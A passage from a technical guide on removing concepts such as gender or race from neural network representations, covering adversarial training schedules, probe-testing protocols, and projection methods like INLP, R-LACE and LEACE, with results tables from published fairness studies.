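**Warm-up.** Keeping λ at zero for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) lets the encoder learn the main task and the adversary catch up. Wang and colleagues did much the same with their photographs. A delay does not eliminate leakage, though. Elazar and Goldberg withheld the adversary's gradient at first and saw no improvement.

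Raising λ gradually avoids disrupting the main task suddenly. With the formula in the last row, λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 halfway through. In Franco and colleagues' schedule, λ is still zero after a fifth of training. This slower schedule is gentler on the main task, but it leaves little time with λ at full strength, which matters if the concept disappears only near the end.

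Giving the adversary a higher learning rate than the encoder helps it keep up as the encoder changes. In the segmentation study, the adversary learned five times as fast as the encoder and used dropout, which randomly switches off 30% of its units during training to limit overfitting. Even with these settings, the adversary did not help when the researchers shrank the outlines in all the women's training labels. The accuracy gap between men and women was 12.2 points with or without it, because the problem was in the labels and hiding gender does not correct them.

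Taking several adversary steps per encoder step also makes the adversary's gradient a better guide to what the representation still contains, but it does not add damping. Mescheder and colleagues show that in the two-number game, taking n adversary steps per encoder step acts like multiplying the step size by √n. The two numbers still circle, and they diverge if the step size is large enough. Unequal learning rates do not stop the circling either. Under plain reversal, a nearly perfect adversary also gives the encoder almost no gradient, so extra steps work better with the 50% target described earlier.

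Resetting the adversary to untrained weights can free it from a poor solution, but it leaves the encoder without useful guidance until the adversary has learned something again. Elazar and Goldberg reset theirs at regular intervals and saw no improvement. With several adversaries, resetting one at a time would avoid the gap in guidance, but they did not test this.

**Checkpoint selection.** Because training may cycle, the last epoch isn't necessarily the best, and the adversary's accuracy can't identify a better one. Main-task performance and a newly trained probe, covered in the next section, should determine the choice. When λ rises during training, early stopping can keep a network trained only with small values of λ. Franco and colleagues stop after five epochs without improvement. If validation performance peaks at epoch 8 and training keeps that version, the network has never trained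 with a λ above 0.016.

They also decide in advance to accept a model only if the gap between groups shrinks and overall AUROC falls by no more than 0.02. Several settings with the smallest gaps fail this test because AUROC falls too far. Orgad and Belinkov choose the strongest setting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy, a rule that does not require group labels in the validation data. Both studies repeat every setting with five random seeds.

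These controls fit together as follows:

```
for epoch in 1 to 25:
    lam = 0.15 * clip((epoch - 6) / 19, 0, 1)
    for batch in training_data:
        repeat k times:
            update the adversary, with the encoder frozen
        update the encoder and task classifier
            on loss_task - lam * loss_adv
    if epoch >= 15:
        train a new probe on the frozen encoder
        save the network, its AUROC and the probe's score

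discard networks more than 0.02 AUROC below ordinary training
keep the one with the lowest probe score
```

It is reasonable to start with k = 1 and use more steps if new probes do much better than the adversary. If no saved network passes the AUROC test, the maximum λ is too high or the task needs some of the concept.

### Losses without an opponent

An orthogonality loss with a fixed concept vector doesn't cause these cycles. Take the penalty λ(u·h)², where u is the concept vector scaled to length one, and suppose gradient descent could move h directly. Each step would multiply u·h by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, that factor is 0.8, so about 11% of the original value is left after ten steps. The magnitude of u·h would grow if ηλ exceeded 1, but this is the ordinary limit on any learning rate.

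Training becomes harder when the encoder moves the concept to a new direction, because u then has to be recomputed. A formula gives the new direction immediately, whereas an adversary has to learn it, so u is never out of date for longer than the interval between updates. Fel and colleagues updated every 50 steps, which was often enough in their bird experiment. But each update changes the loss function, so the training curve jumps, and an optimizer with momentum will keep applying gradients computed with the old u for a while.

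Very frequent updates have a cost too, because they usually rely on few examples. Suppose a layer has 512 independent activations with standard deviation 1, and each update compares the averages of 64 examples per group. Even if the groups do not differ at all, chance produces a difference vector with a length of about

√512 × √(2/64) = 4.

With this much noise, the vector estimated for a real difference of length 1 would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with the true one. With 1,024 examples per group, the similarity rises to about 0.71. The problem gets worse as removal succeeds, because the real difference shrinks while the noise does not. Using more examples, or averaging each new vector with earlier ones, gives a steadier direction.

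Penalties that compare whole distributions can make training unstable for a similar reason. In the segmentation study, Parikh and colleagues penalized maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two groups' distributions, on 512 encoder features and found training unstable. Training was steadier when they applied the penalty to the network's two output scores instead, though this version no longer constrains the representation. They attribute the improvement mostly to the smaller number of dimensions.

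### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Main-task accuracy stays at chance | λ is too high too early, or there are too many adversaries | Add a warm-up, lower the maximum λ, use fewer adversaries |
| Main-task accuracy falls steadily as λ rises | The task needs some of the concept | Stop the rise earlier, or make the loss class-conditional |
| The adversary is almost always right and the encoder hardly changes | A confident adversary passes back almost no gradient | Use the 50% target, or slow the adversary down |
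| The adversary's accuracy falls far below chance | The encoder has overshot and swapped the groups | Use an uncertainty target, lower λ or the encoder's learning rate |
| Both losses swing more and more widely | Simultaneous updates with too large a step | Alternate, lower the learning rates, replace Adam with plain gradient descent, add mild weight decay to the adversary |
| The adversary is at chance but a new probe is not | The adversary lags behind the encoder or is too weak | Take more adversary steps, raise its learning rate, use several adversaries |
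| Early stopping keeps a network with high leakage | The best task score came before λ had risen | Start counting only once λ has reached its maximum |
| Random seeds give very different leakage | Runs end at different points of a cycle | Compare several checkpoints per run, average the weights over late steps |
| An orthogonality penalty is near zero but a linear probe succeeds | The concept has moved to another direction | Recompute the concept vector more often |
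| The concept vector changes sharply at every update | Too few examples, or little linear difference left | Use more examples, average successive vectors, stop updating once linear probes are at chance |

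## Testing whether the concept is gone

The usual way to test whether removal worked is to train a new probe on the representation, because the adversary's own score can't establish this. A probe shows only whether someone could still predict the concept from the representation. Separate tests are needed to check whether the network uses the concept and whether its decisions differ between groups, and a network often passes one of these three tests but fails another.

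### A protocol for probes

1. Freeze the encoder after all training has finished, with dropout switched off. The probe then works on a representation that no longer changes, which rules out the lag that let new classifiers beat the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's study. Any later fine-tuning makes the result invalid.

2. Train and test the probe on people the encoder has never seen, and keep all of one person's records on the same side of the split. An encoder can learn to hide the gender of its training users without learning to hide anyone else's. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, suggest that this explains some of the perfect scores reported for recommender systems. New data also rule out the opposite error, a probe that has memorized quirks of its sample. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019),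 in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the tests on networks that predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The probe generalized poorly to new tweets, even from the same source.

3. Train several kinds of probe, choose the best on validation data, and report its score on test data. This guards against a probe that is too weak. In Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, nonlinear probes recovered more than linear ones. But Vassøy and colleagues found that a neural classifier could do worse than a very simple score when guessing users' gender or age from their recommendations. An overfitted probe may also score 50% on new people even if the concept is still there. Running the same probes on an ordinary network provides a check, because if they fail there too, their failure after removal means nothing.

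4. Balance the probe's data so that each main-task label has equal numbers from every group, and give the probe the label as an extra input. Balancing rules out a probe that succeeds only because the task predicts the concept. The extra input catches information about the concept that, as described earlier, only someone who knows the right answer can extract. Elazar and Goldberg state that zero leakage guarantees equal error rates in their balanced setting, but a model that is right about every woman and wrong about every man is a counterexample. On balanced data it labels half of each group positive, so its output alone reveals nothing about gender.

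5. Probe every layer that feeds the output, and the output itself. This rules out a shortcut connection that carries the concept around the tested layer. It can also reveal a concept stored in a form that the probe missed but a later layer makes easier to read. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures leakage at both the last hidden layer and the output.

6. Report the uncertainty. For accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 test people and 1 point with 10,000. That covers only chance in the choice of test people. Chance in training requires several complete runs, including the encoder. When Shen and colleagues removed race from a tweet classifier with adversaries, probe accuracy averaged 78.8% over five runs, give or take 6 points.

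Even if every probe fails to recover the concept, one that wasn't tried might succeed. Shen and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what an attacker could recover.

### Why 50% can be the wrong target

Suppose that 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women, 80% of the surgeons are men, and the two occupations are equally common. A network that stores only the occupation has a clean representation. A probe can still guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, and it will be right 80% of the time. In general, the accuracy available from the main-task label alone is

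Σ P(Y = y) × maxₐ P(A = a | Y = y),

summed over the labels y. Forcing the probe down to 50% would mean damaging the occupation prediction, for the same reason that marginal invariance is costly when prevalence differs.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) observed this effect in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained networks in a way that did not reward learning the concept, then probed for it. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the task label were unrelated, and it rose as the two became more correlated. In their adversarial experiments, too, probe accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on this correlation.

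A score of 80% does not prove that the representation is free of gender information, either. A network could store each person's gender, with a random 20% of the entries flipped, and store nothing about occupation. A probe would again be right 80% of the time. Balanced data distinguish the two networks, because the probe's accuracy falls to 50% on the first and stays at 80% on the second.

A balanced set can include just 4,000 of the 10,000 people in this example, because only 1,000 are male nurses and 1,000 are female surgeons. It is better to keep everyone and give the rare combinations four times the weight, which gives about the precision of 6,400 people. If the aim is privacy, the probe should also run on the original proportions, because an attacker can exploit the link between occupation and gender.

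### A gender probe that also uses occupation

Many removal methods rely on a probe to locate the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a probe can also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

A classifier's *margin* is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, many boundaries have the same accuracy. Under mild conditions, long training with cross-entropy loss tends towards the boundary with the largest margin.

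Suppose a representation has two coordinates, occupation and gender. The first is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The ideal gender probe has direction (0, 1), so it ignores occupation. The table compares it with a slanted probe, whose direction is (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows each person's coordinates after a projection removes the slanted direction.

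| Person | Position | Distance from the ideal boundary | Distance from the slanted boundary | Position after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | (0.32, −0.24) |
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |
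| Female surgeon | (−1, 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | (−1.6, 1.2) |

Both probes classify all six people correctly. The ideal probe's margin is 0.8 and the slanted probe's is 1.0, so training favours the slanted one. The two people nearest the ideal boundary have the usual occupation for their gender, so adding some occupation to the probe moves them further from the boundary. This change moves the male nurse and the female surgeon closer, but they started far enough away that the margin still grows.

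The general proof works the same way. Tilt the ideal probe by an angle θ towards the task features. A person at distance d from the old boundary is now at distance

d cos θ + t sin θ,

where t measures how strongly that person's task features point to the correct gender. For a small angle, the first term shrinks by only about dθ²/2, while the second grows by about tθ. If t is positive for everyone nearest the boundary, a small enough tilt therefore increases the margin. Everyone else starts further away, so a small tilt cannot make them the nearest. The correlation has to hold only for the people nearest the boundary, not for the whole dataset. When the concept occupies a single coordinate, this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

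### What the slant does to projection

Projecting out the slanted direction means subtracting each person's component along it. For the female nurse at (1, 2), the component is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the new position is

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24).

The female nurse's occupation coordinate is now negative, so a classifier that reads only that coordinate labels her a surgeon. The male nurse at (1, −2) has a component of −1, so the projection moves him to (1.6, −1.2) and the classifier still labels him a nurse. Projecting out the ideal direction would have moved both nurses to (1, 0).

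After the projection, a point at (m, g) has the occupation coordinate 0.64m − 0.48g. The classifier's predictions did not depend on gender before the projection, but now they do because its input depends on g.

The projection does not remove gender either. For the four people who did not land at (0, 0), the sign of the second coordinate still gives their gender. Repeating the procedure would remove the one remaining direction and, with it, the occupation information. Kumar and colleagues prove that both problems occur in *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a linear probe, projects out its direction and repeats. The first projection mixes or damages features in a way that later ones cannot undo, and enough projections can erase everything.

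Retraining the occupation classifier may not help. If most people are at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), the best single threshold along the remaining line separates women from men, so the new classifier would label women as nurses and men as surgeons.

### What it does to adversarial training

The main-task classifier can also gain a larger margin by using the concept. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training, one trainable linear layer follows a frozen encoder and feeds both the task classifier and the adversary.

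For the six people in the table, a layer that outputs only the occupation coordinate gives the task classifier a margin of 0.60. Weights of 0.99 on occupation and 0.14 on gender raise the margin to 0.71, so the task loss is lower for the layer that uses gender. Each person's output has the same sign with both layers, so an adversary that guesses gender from the sign is equally accurate with either, and its accuracy doesn't reveal that the second layer uses gender.

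The second part of the theorem is that the combined loss can also favour the layer that uses the concept. This requires the two labels to agree for the examples nearest the task boundary, and the concept features to predict the task label strongly enough there.

These proofs assume linear classifiers trained to maximize the margin, a frozen encoder, and separate coordinates for the task and the concept. They show that the methods can fail even when the concept is easy to isolate, but not how often this happens in a deep network.

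### Four datasets

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on three text datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. They trained it with ordinary cross-entropy loss and kept updating the encoder during the adversarial experiments. A fourth, synthetic dataset had 1,000 sequences of words. Its main task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sequence length, which they controlled by adding ten copies of the word "pad".

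The experiments varied how often the concept and the task label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards, and repeated every setting with three random seeds. The projection tests started with clean classifiers, trained on examples that all had the same concept value. For MultiNLI, for example, these were sentences without negation words. Since these classifiers did not use the concept, a good removal method should not have changed their predictions.

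| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Clean classifier after repeated projection | Adversarial compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Falls to guessing, except at 50% agreement | Relies less on the concept, but still clearly does |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% accuracy, except at 50% agreement | No significant improvement |
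| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race, estimated from dialect and location | Below 60% accuracy, except at 50% agreement | No significant improvement |
| Synthetic text | Is there a number word? | Length | Falls to guessing at every level of agreement | Relies on the concept when labels are noisy; ordinary training does not |

In the projection tests, the task classifier stayed fixed. When the researchers retrained it after every projection, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% on the three datasets they report when agreement was above 80%.

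Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic data with 80% agreement, when accuracy first dropped, adding or removing the padding changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The original classifier had ignored length, so stopping at that point to protect accuracy would have left a classifier that relied more on the concept than the original did.

Here accuracy dropped after projection even for networks that were not using the concept. This weakens a common inference, which *Amnesic Probing* makes, that a network was using a concept if its accuracy drops after projection.

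In another test, adversarial training started from clean classifiers, which had been trained on data where the concept and the label were uncorrelated. When training continued on correlated data, the classifiers began to use the concept in both MultiNLI and the synthetic text. For MultiNLI, the correlated data may be the cause, since ordinary training on such data made the classifier rely on negation words even more. The synthetic result is better evidence against the adversary, because ordinary training on the same noisy data left the classifier clean. Stronger dropout reduced the use of the concept in the synthetic text.

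The results at 50% agreement suggest that balancing the probe's training data is a partial remedy. Projection did far less harm with balanced data on all three real datasets, so balancing matters for removing a concept as well as for testing. It does not guarantee an unslanted probe, since the examples nearest the boundary can still be correlated by chance.

### Measuring whether the model uses the concept

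Probe accuracy cannot show how much a classifier relies on a concept, so Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. It applies to a two-valued task label and a two-valued concept. The majority group contains the usual combinations, such as female nurses and male surgeons, and the minority group contains the others. A classifier that relies on gender will do badly on the minority. Its score is

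ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|,

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier that does not use the concept. If the classifier is right about 72% of the minority and the clean one about 90%, then

ψ = |1 − 0.72/0.90| = 0.20.

To check the score, the researchers compared it with the effect of adding or removing padding in the synthetic text. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only about six data points, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

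The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the concept. A classifier that guesses at random gets 50% of the minority right, which gives a score of 0.44. Accuracy on the majority helps to show whether the classifier relies on the concept. A classifier with 72% accuracy on the minority and 95% on the majority probably does, while one with 72% on both may simply be worse at the task.

The clean classifier is another source of error. The simplest way to get one is to train on a single group, such as female nurses and surgeons. A classifier trained this way has less data and may do worse on men, which lowers Acc* and can make the tested classifier look cleaner than it is.

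If people can edit the concept in the input, a direct test is better. They can swap "he" and "she" in a biography and record how the prediction changes. This requires no clean classifier, but it misses subtler signs of gender. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the removal method itself by applying it to a clean classifier and checking that the classifier does not start to use the concept.

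### When the three findings disagree

A concept can be easy to predict from a representation without affecting the output. Vassøy and colleagues trained film recommenders on ratings from about 6,000 people and tried to guess new users' gender and age, first from the representation and then from the top 40 recommendations. When the AUROC for the representation fell to about 0.6, the AUROC for the recommendations was already close to 0.5. Removal methods with the same AUROC for the representation could also produce quite different recommendations.

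Conversely, a model can use the concept and still have small gaps between groups. Shen and colleagues compared several methods on tweets, with sentiment as the task and race as the concept, and on the biographies, with occupation as the task and gender as the concept. Race and sentiment agreed in 80% of the tweet training data, while the test data were balanced. Each cell in the table gives, in order, task accuracy, the accuracy of a neural probe for the concept, and the true-positive-rate gap in percentage points (a root mean square over the task labels).

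| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 / 87.9 / 38.8 | 82.3 / 98.0 / 14.9 |
| Repeated projection | 73.3 / 86.7 / 14.4 | 82.3 / 97.6 / 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 75.6 / 78.8 / 9.6 | 81.9 / 88.6 / 9.4 |
| Sampling adjusted to reduce unequal outcomes | 75.1 / 88.4 / 9.4 | 82.2 / 98.0 / 10.5 |
| Concept supplied to the model, with balanced training | 76.2 / 100.0 / 9.9 | 83.7 / 100.0 / 9.6 |
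| Penalty for grouping people by the concept | 75.8 / 54.2 / 11.9 | 82.1 / 76.3 / 15.7 |

The model that received the person's race or gender as an input had some of the smallest gaps. The last method hid the concept best, but its gap on the biographies was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Across the methods, how well the concept was hidden correlated only weakly with how fair the outcomes were. The correlation was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies, so on the biographies, better hiding went with slightly less fair outcomes.

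Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the concept does not imply fair outcomes. This does not contradict the guarantees described earlier, which require exact invariance. The correlations are weak evidence about other methods. The researchers calculated them from 20,000 simulated points for each family of methods, but based the simulations on only five real runs per method.

Outcomes can also differ between groups when a model ignores the concept. Vassøy and colleagues tested a rule that recommends the most popular items to everyone, skipping any that the user already has. In synthetic data where two groups had different tastes, the recommendations still revealed the user's group. The rule often recommended items popular in one group to members of the other, because fewer of them already had those items.

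### Gender in a concept bottleneck

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image for many named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. In principle, an engineer can remove gender by deleting the concepts that indicate it. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities. The pretrained model CLIP scored each photograph for nearly 2,000 concepts.

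Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification as Wang and colleagues did, by comparing how much the predicted labels reveal about gender with how much true labels reveal when given the same amount of random error. Deleting the 46 concepts that a language model rated most biased and retraining the final layer did not reduce the amplification. Tong and colleagues suggest that the new layer inferred gender from combinations of other concepts. When they trained a model to predict gender from the concept scores, "clay" and "a mat" were among the strongest signs of a man, and "a goal" and "a mixer" were among the strongest signs of a woman.

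Setting the deleted concepts' scores to zero without retraining reduced bias amplification by 0.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. It worked better to keep only each photograph's highest concept scores and train the final layer against an adversary trained to predict gender from that layer's output.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on CLIP's image features | 44.10 | 8.68 |
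| The same, with an adversary | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Concept bottleneck, highest scores only | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| The same, with an adversary | 42.69 | 6.29 |

The best model amplified bias 28% less than the plain network and was 1.4 points less accurate. But adversarial training changed only the final layer, not the concept scores that feed it, so a probe could recover as much information about gender from those scores as before. The predictions reveal less about gender, but the training adds no privacy if the scores themselves are shared.

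## Projecting the concept out after training, and how the two approaches compare

Post-hoc projection inserts a linear map at one layer of a trained network and passes the result to the later layers. It requires no retraining, so it is the obvious alternative to an adversarial loss.

### Choosing the projection

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the repeated projection that Kumar and colleagues tested. Each round trains a linear classifier with weight vector w and replaces every h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The rounds stop once new classifiers do little better than chance.

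R-LACE, from 2022, chooses the whole projection at once. It sets up a contest like adversarial training, except that the encoder stays frozen. A linear classifier w minimizes its average loss on the projected activations, while the projection P maximizes that loss:

max over P, min over w: average of ℓ(w·Ph, a).

P must be an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of directions. These matrices do not form a convex set, so R-LACE searches a larger convex set and then rounds the result to such a projection.

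LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no search because it has a formula. Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, describe its steps. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects them onto the directions that correlate with the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from the original activations:

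r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − m).

Here m is the average of h, Σ is its covariance matrix, and W = Σ^(−1/2) does the rescaling. P projects onto the columns of WΣ_hA, where Σ_hA is the covariance between h and the concept labels. (If some directions have no variance, pseudo-inverses replace the inverses.) With two groups whose averages differ by δ, the formula becomes

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

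The fraction measures how much of the concept is in h, and LEACE removes that amount along δ. LEACE therefore uses one vector to detect the concept and another to remove it.

The earlier example, with h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, shows why this matters. The concept c is 0 or 1 equally often, and n is unrelated information that averages zero. The table compares two people who differ only in the concept.

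| | c = 1, n = 2 | c = 0, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| INLP, one round | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| R-LACE, one direction removed | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| LEACE | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

INLP's first classifier has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction moves half of the concept into the second activation, so INLP needs a second round, which erases everything. R-LACE removes the first activation and keeps the second. LEACE replaces c with its average, 0.5, and keeps n in both activations.

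### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE, every group has the same average activations, m. No linear predictor of the concept can then achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error. The proof is short. Let g(h) = Bh + b be any linear predictor. For people in group a, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(g(r(h)), a) | A = a] ≥ ℓ(g(m), a).

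Averaged over the groups, the loss of g is at least the loss of always predicting the constant g(m). Among all maps of the form Mh + b that guarantee this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the averages and covariances, and the group averages will differ slightly in a new sample. It doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, including the network's own later layers. It also doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the earlier example of activations at ±2 and ±1, a single threshold was right 75% of the time, although both groups averaged zero.

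LEACE can also remove information the main task needs, because it equalizes the groups' overall averages without taking the main-task label into account. Suppose a layer has one activation, which is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and that 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The activation then averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. LEACE equalizes these averages by mapping everyone to the overall average, which also erases the difference between nurses and surgeons.

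### Removing what a linear map leaves

With activations at ±2 in one group and ±1 in the other, LEACE changes nothing, because the averages already match. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to such cases. Their method, *iterative gradient-based projection* (IGBP), trains a small neural network f whose sign predicts the group, then moves each h towards the boundary where f is zero:

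h − f(h)∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖².

If f is linear, the formula gives INLP's projection. In the example, the network could learn f(h) = |h| − 1.5. The formula then moves +2 and +1 to +1.5, and −2 and −1 to −1.5. This makes the two groups identical, while each activation keeps its sign. On real data, the method repeats the process, training a new network after each move.

The researchers compared IGBP with three other methods on word vectors, tweets (race and sentiment) and biographies (gender and occupation). They included a version of R-LACE that works in a transformed space to catch some nonlinear signals. The table gives percentages, with true-positive-rate gaps in percentage points. The probes for tweets and biographies are neural networks.

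| Method | Word vectors: linear / nonlinear probe | Tweets: task accuracy / gap / probe | Biographies, frozen BERT: task accuracy / gap / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 73.9 / 30.2 / 75.7 | 79.9 / 15.6 / 99.3 |
| INLP | 55.0 / 94.4 | 69.6 / 17.6 / 62.3 | 75.7 / 13.5 / 95.8 |
| R-LACE | 53.8 / 92.5 | 73.0 / 13.5 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 13.5 / 98.6 |
| R-LACE, nonlinear version | 60.0 / 96.2 | 72.9 / 29.3 / 73.6 | 78.2 / 13.7 / 97.4 |
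| IGBP | 56.6 / 69.9 | 72.9 / 9.2 / 56.5 | 78.8 / 9.9 / 69.7 |

INLP and R-LACE removed nearly all the gender information that a linear probe could find in word vectors, but a nonlinear probe still identified gender more than 92% of the time. IGBP removed much more of this information and lowered task accuracy by about a point, though a probe still recovered gender from the biographies 70% of the time.

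Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went further by matching the groups' whole distributions. Their method learns an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r directions, where U has one column per direction. It minimizes

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD².

The first term keeps the columns of U at right angles and of length one. The second is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' projected activations,

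MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from one group, y and y′ from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how close two vectors are. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With this k, it is zero only then.

On its own, the method performed poorly on strong linear signals. A two-stage version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, then matches the distributions of what remains. The table compares this version, at low r, with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to spread out the representations within each group.

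| Method | Biographies: gender probe / occupation accuracy / gap | Tweets: race probe / sentiment accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 / 80.0 / 15.6 | 88.0 / 75.8 / 15.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 / 55.6 / 7.3 | 53.7 / 73.9 / 7.1 |
| KRaM | 56.4 / 51.4 / 6.5 | 53.7 / 73.9 / 6.6 |
| LEACE, then density matching (r = 50 for biographies, 15 for tweets) | 54.1 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 57.2 / 70.2 / 5.1 |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time, so the last method hid gender almost completely from this probe, but occupation accuracy fell by 26 points. Keeping 150 directions instead of 50 raised occupation accuracy to 65.5%, with gender probe accuracy at 55.9%.

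Much of this drop probably comes from requiring marginal invariance when men and women hold different occupations, rather than from the algorithms. On the tweets, where every combination of race and sentiment is equally common, FaRM and KRaM lost only two points. Density matching lost more, perhaps because it can only delete whole directions. In the ±2 and ±1 example, it would have to delete the whole activation, whereas IGBP keeps the sign.

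### Adversaries that learn different things

In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) give the most informative comparison of adversarial training with projection. They predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad while removing information about the author's race, estimated from dialect. In the training data, 40% of tweets were happy and written in African American English, 40% were sad and written in Standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. The test data had equal numbers of all four.

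They used a frozen copy of DeepMoji, a network pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets, to turn each tweet into 2,304 numbers. On top of DeepMoji, they trained two layers of 300 units each and a linear output layer. The adversaries took the output of the second 300-unit layer as their input.

Elazar and Goldberg had found that several adversaries work better than one, though erratically. Han and colleagues suspected that adversaries which differ only in their random starting weights end up learning the same thing. They therefore added a *difference loss*. Each of three adversaries has two hidden layers and an output. Let Hᵢ be the matrix of adversary i's last hidden activations, with one row per tweet in the batch and one column per unit. The loss is

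λ_diff Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖², summed over all pairs i ≠ j.

Each entry of HᵢᵀHⱼ is the inner product, over the batch, between a unit in one adversary and a unit in another. If two units both output (1, 2) on a batch of two tweets, their inner product is 5 and the penalty is positive, but if they output (1, 2) and (2, −1), their inner product is zero. To keep the penalty low, the adversaries have to detect different signs of race, and the encoder then has to remove all of them.

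The adversaries can also lower the penalty by shrinking their activations. When λ_diff was too high, they became too weak to detect race, and both accuracy and fairness suffered. The researchers chose a λ_diff of about 5,000 and an adversarial weight λ of 0.8. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three helped little.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The last two columns show how often a linear probe identified race, first from the last hidden layer and then from the network's output. Chance accuracy is 50%.

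| Method | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | True-negative-rate gap | Race probe on hidden layer | Race probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three orthogonal adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

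INLP hid race in the hidden layer far better than the orthogonal adversaries, which hid almost none of it. But the adversaries' decisions were much more equal and more accurate, while INLP's remained almost as unequal as before and became less accurate. The difference loss also made the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the true-positive-rate gap from 3.5 points to 1.8.

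### How a leaky layer can produce fairer decisions

The final layer reduces 300 activations to a decision score, so it can discard most of the information a probe uses. After adversarial training, race was easy to find in the hidden layer (84.5%) but much harder in the output (61.1%). After INLP, the figures were nearly the same (66.6% and 66.2%), so the decision score contained almost all the race information that a linear probe could still extract from the hidden layer.

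The adversaries may have achieved this by shrinking the activations that encode race. Suppose one activation is +1 or −1 depending on sentiment, and another is +0.01 or −0.01 depending on race. A linear probe can identify race every time by giving the second activation a weight of 1,000, but a sentiment classifier with ordinary weights barely responds to it. Adversarial training rewards the encoder for shrinking whatever the adversary currently uses, and in this example that is enough to stop race from changing the classifier's decisions. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

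INLP's good probe score is less surprising, because a linear probe is close to what the method trains against. Its poor fairness may come partly from the skewed data. In the training set, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy, against 20% of the Standard American English ones. Complete linear removal makes the average score equal in both groups. If the score rises by D from sad to happy tweets in each group, then

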